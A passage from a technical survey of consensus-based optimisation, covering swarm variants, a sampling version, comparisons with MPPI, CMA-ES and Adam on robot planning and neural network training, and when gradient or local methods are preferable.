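Lu and colleagues argue that the consensus method needs a large α, which is likely to damage its solutions, though large values helped in most of the experiments described earlier. They tested their own method on a one-dimensional function that has many local minima and a global minimiser near 1.54. When the agents started between −3 and 3, plain gradient descent from the same number of points did about equally well. The table shows the success rates over 1,000 runs when all agents started between −3 and −1, a range that excludes the minimiser. Adam is a popular gradient method that adapts its step sizes.

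| Agents | Swarm with mass | Gradient descent, fixed step | Gradient descent, adjusted step | Adam, large first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36.5% | 0% | 1.8% | 40.2% |
| 10 | 83.1% | 0% | 5.2% | 47.9% |
| 20 | 99.5% | 0% | 12.8% | 88.7% |
| 30 | 100% | 0% | 21.8% | 93.9% |

The mass transfer helps here, since gradient descent with an adjusted step is the same algorithm without it. The experiment did not include consensus-based optimisation. The convergence theorem shows that the gradient tends to zero along the sequence of best agents, but this also happens at local minimisers, so the theorem does not guarantee a global one. One agent drops out each round, so a group of ten has only about nine rounds to explore. *Swarm-based optimization with random descent* (2023) replaces the gradient with randomly chosen downhill directions so that the agents explore more of the search space.

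### When the aim is a distribution

In statistics, f often measures how badly parameters fit some data, and the user wants to know the whole range of plausible parameters. Consensus-based sampling is meant to leave the agents distributed in proportion to e^(−f) instead of gathering them at the minimiser. The noise must therefore not vanish, and it must have the right size. The constant noise described earlier does not, because it gives the agents a final variance of δ²/(2λ), which does not depend on f.

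One solution is to take the size of the noise from the group itself. In one dimension, let f(x) = x²/(2A), so that the target is a normal distribution with variance A. If the agents are normally distributed with variance V, weighting them by e^(−αf) reduces their variance to

1 / (1/V + α/A).

Suppose the noise drives the group's variance V toward (1 + α) times this weighted variance. The two are equal exactly when V = A. With A = 4 and α = 1, the weighted variance at V = 1 is 0.8, so the noise drives V toward 1.6 and the group widens. At V = 4, the weighted variance is 2, so V stays at 4. Without the factor (1 + α), V would shrink to zero and the sampler would become an optimiser.

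For sampling, α can stay moderate, and the agents' final spread is part of the result. The agents settle into a normal distribution, so the method can approximate targets with several peaks or heavy tails but not reproduce them exactly.

### Tests on simulated robots

Sun and colleagues compared consensus-based optimisation with MPPI and CMA-ES on three planning problems. All methods used the same number of samples per round and, where possible, the same starting population.

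| Task | Variables | Samples per round | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer a point around a wall and through obstacles | 200 | 1,000 | The consensus method reached the goal region; the other two got stuck |
| Swing up two linked poles on a cart with a weak motor | 100 | 5,000 | The consensus method had the lowest cost; CMA-ES fluctuated strongly |
| Move a humanoid with 23 joints to a target in two seconds | 138 | 10,000 | The consensus method had a much lower cost, but its runs varied widely |

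Sun and colleagues plot the costs as curves but give no figures for the size of the advantage. In all three tasks a poor plan can look good at first, so a method that searches widely should do well. The wall in the first task, for example, extends so that driving straight toward the goal ends in a local minimum.

The comparison may still be biased towards the consensus method. Sun and colleagues matched the noise settings by using the same number for σ and for the initial spread of the other methods' clouds, 10 in the first task. But σ multiplies an agent's distance from c, whereas the width of an MPPI cloud is in the units of the motor commands, so equal numbers do not mean equal exploration. The first task used the team's own simplified CMA, which lacked the usual adaptation of the overall step size, while the other two used a public implementation. CMA-ES also normally uses small populations,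 by default about 18 for 138 variables. With 10,000 evaluations it could make more than 500 updates instead of one. A fairer test would give each method the same total number of evaluations and a population size that suits it. All the robots were simulated.

### Tests on neural networks

In 2019, *A consensus-based global optimization method for high dimensional machine learning problems* tested the method by training a network with 7,290 parameters and no hidden layer to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST. The network classified 82 per cent of new images correctly when trained with 100 agents, and about 90 per cent with 10,000. A group of 1,000 agents did slightly better than the best of 1,000 separate runs of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from small random samples of the data. Those runs used the consensus method's step size of 0.1 without separate tuning,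 and few users would need so many runs.

*Mean-Field Model for Two-Layer Neural Networks Trained with Consensus-Based Optimization* (De Deyn, Herty and Samaey, 2026) compares the method with Adam on networks with one hidden layer. In the first experiment, a network with 100 hidden neurons learned a sine curve from 8,000 noisy points. With 200 agents, the consensus method reached a lower error than Adam and trained more steadily, but Adam had to use the consensus method's step size of 0.1.

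On MNIST, with its step size tuned to 0.001, Adam reached a significantly lower training error than the consensus method, and did so sooner. The network had 20 hidden neurons and about 15,900 parameters, and the consensus method used 1,000 agents. The reversal from the sine curve experiment suggests that much of the consensus method's lead there came from Adam's unsuitable step size, although the MNIST network also had about 50 times as many parameters.

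On MNIST, a hybrid in which each agent took 70 per cent of an Adam step and 30 per cent of a consensus step did best. Its error fell faster per pass through the data than with either method alone. The agents stabilised one another, so the hybrid could use a step size ten times larger than Adam could alone. But each of the 1,000 agents computes its own gradient, so one pass takes at least 1,000 times as much computation as a pass of a single Adam run. The experiment therefore does not show that the hybrid is faster for the same amount of computation.

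De Deyn and colleagues also trained 100 networks at once, each on a sine curve shifted by a different amount. They used only 200 agents and computed each network's consensus point from all of them. The error fell on all 100 tasks. Sharing agents saves memory when the tasks have similar solutions, but the method must still evaluate every agent on every task.

### Where gradients or local methods are better

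When a gradient is available, it usually provides far more information for the same amount of computation. For a neural network with 15,900 parameters, computing the slope for every parameter takes only a few times as long as evaluating the error once. A thousand agents require a thousand evaluations per round, which produce only a thousand error values. Adam or a similar gradient method is therefore the better choice for training an ordinary network on a smooth error function.

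Fornasier and colleagues note that for convex problems, which have no misleading local minima, the work specialised methods need grows like a power of d and of log(1/ε), so each further digit of accuracy takes about the same amount of work. Under the guarantee for consensus-based optimisation, reducing the mean squared error tenfold takes about 100 times as many evaluations.

Local methods are also better at the end of a difficult search. If a run on the Rastrigin example has brought the agents to within 0.05 of the global minimiser, one gradient step of size 0.01 reduces the distance to about 0.0005. With λ = 1, σ = 0.5 and h = 0.1, the consensus method needs about 52 rounds for the same hundredfold reduction, even if c is already exact. With 100 agents, that is 5,200 evaluations. A user can stop the consensus run once the group has settled in one valley and continue from c with a local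 method. If f has no usable gradient, the user can switch to CMA-ES, starting with a narrow cloud around c. Either method makes the result more accurate, but neither can correct it if the group has settled in the wrong valley.

The choice of method also depends on how many evaluations are possible. A hundred agents over 100 rounds make 10,000 evaluations, which take a week if each lasts a minute and they run one after another. Since all agents in a round can be evaluated at the same time, 100 processors reduce this to under two hours. Consensus-based optimisation is most attractive when evaluations are fast or run in parallel, gradients are missing or misleading, and the good region is wide enough for a group of practical size to find. With only a few hundred evaluations, the group must be so small or the run so short that early collapse becomes likely.
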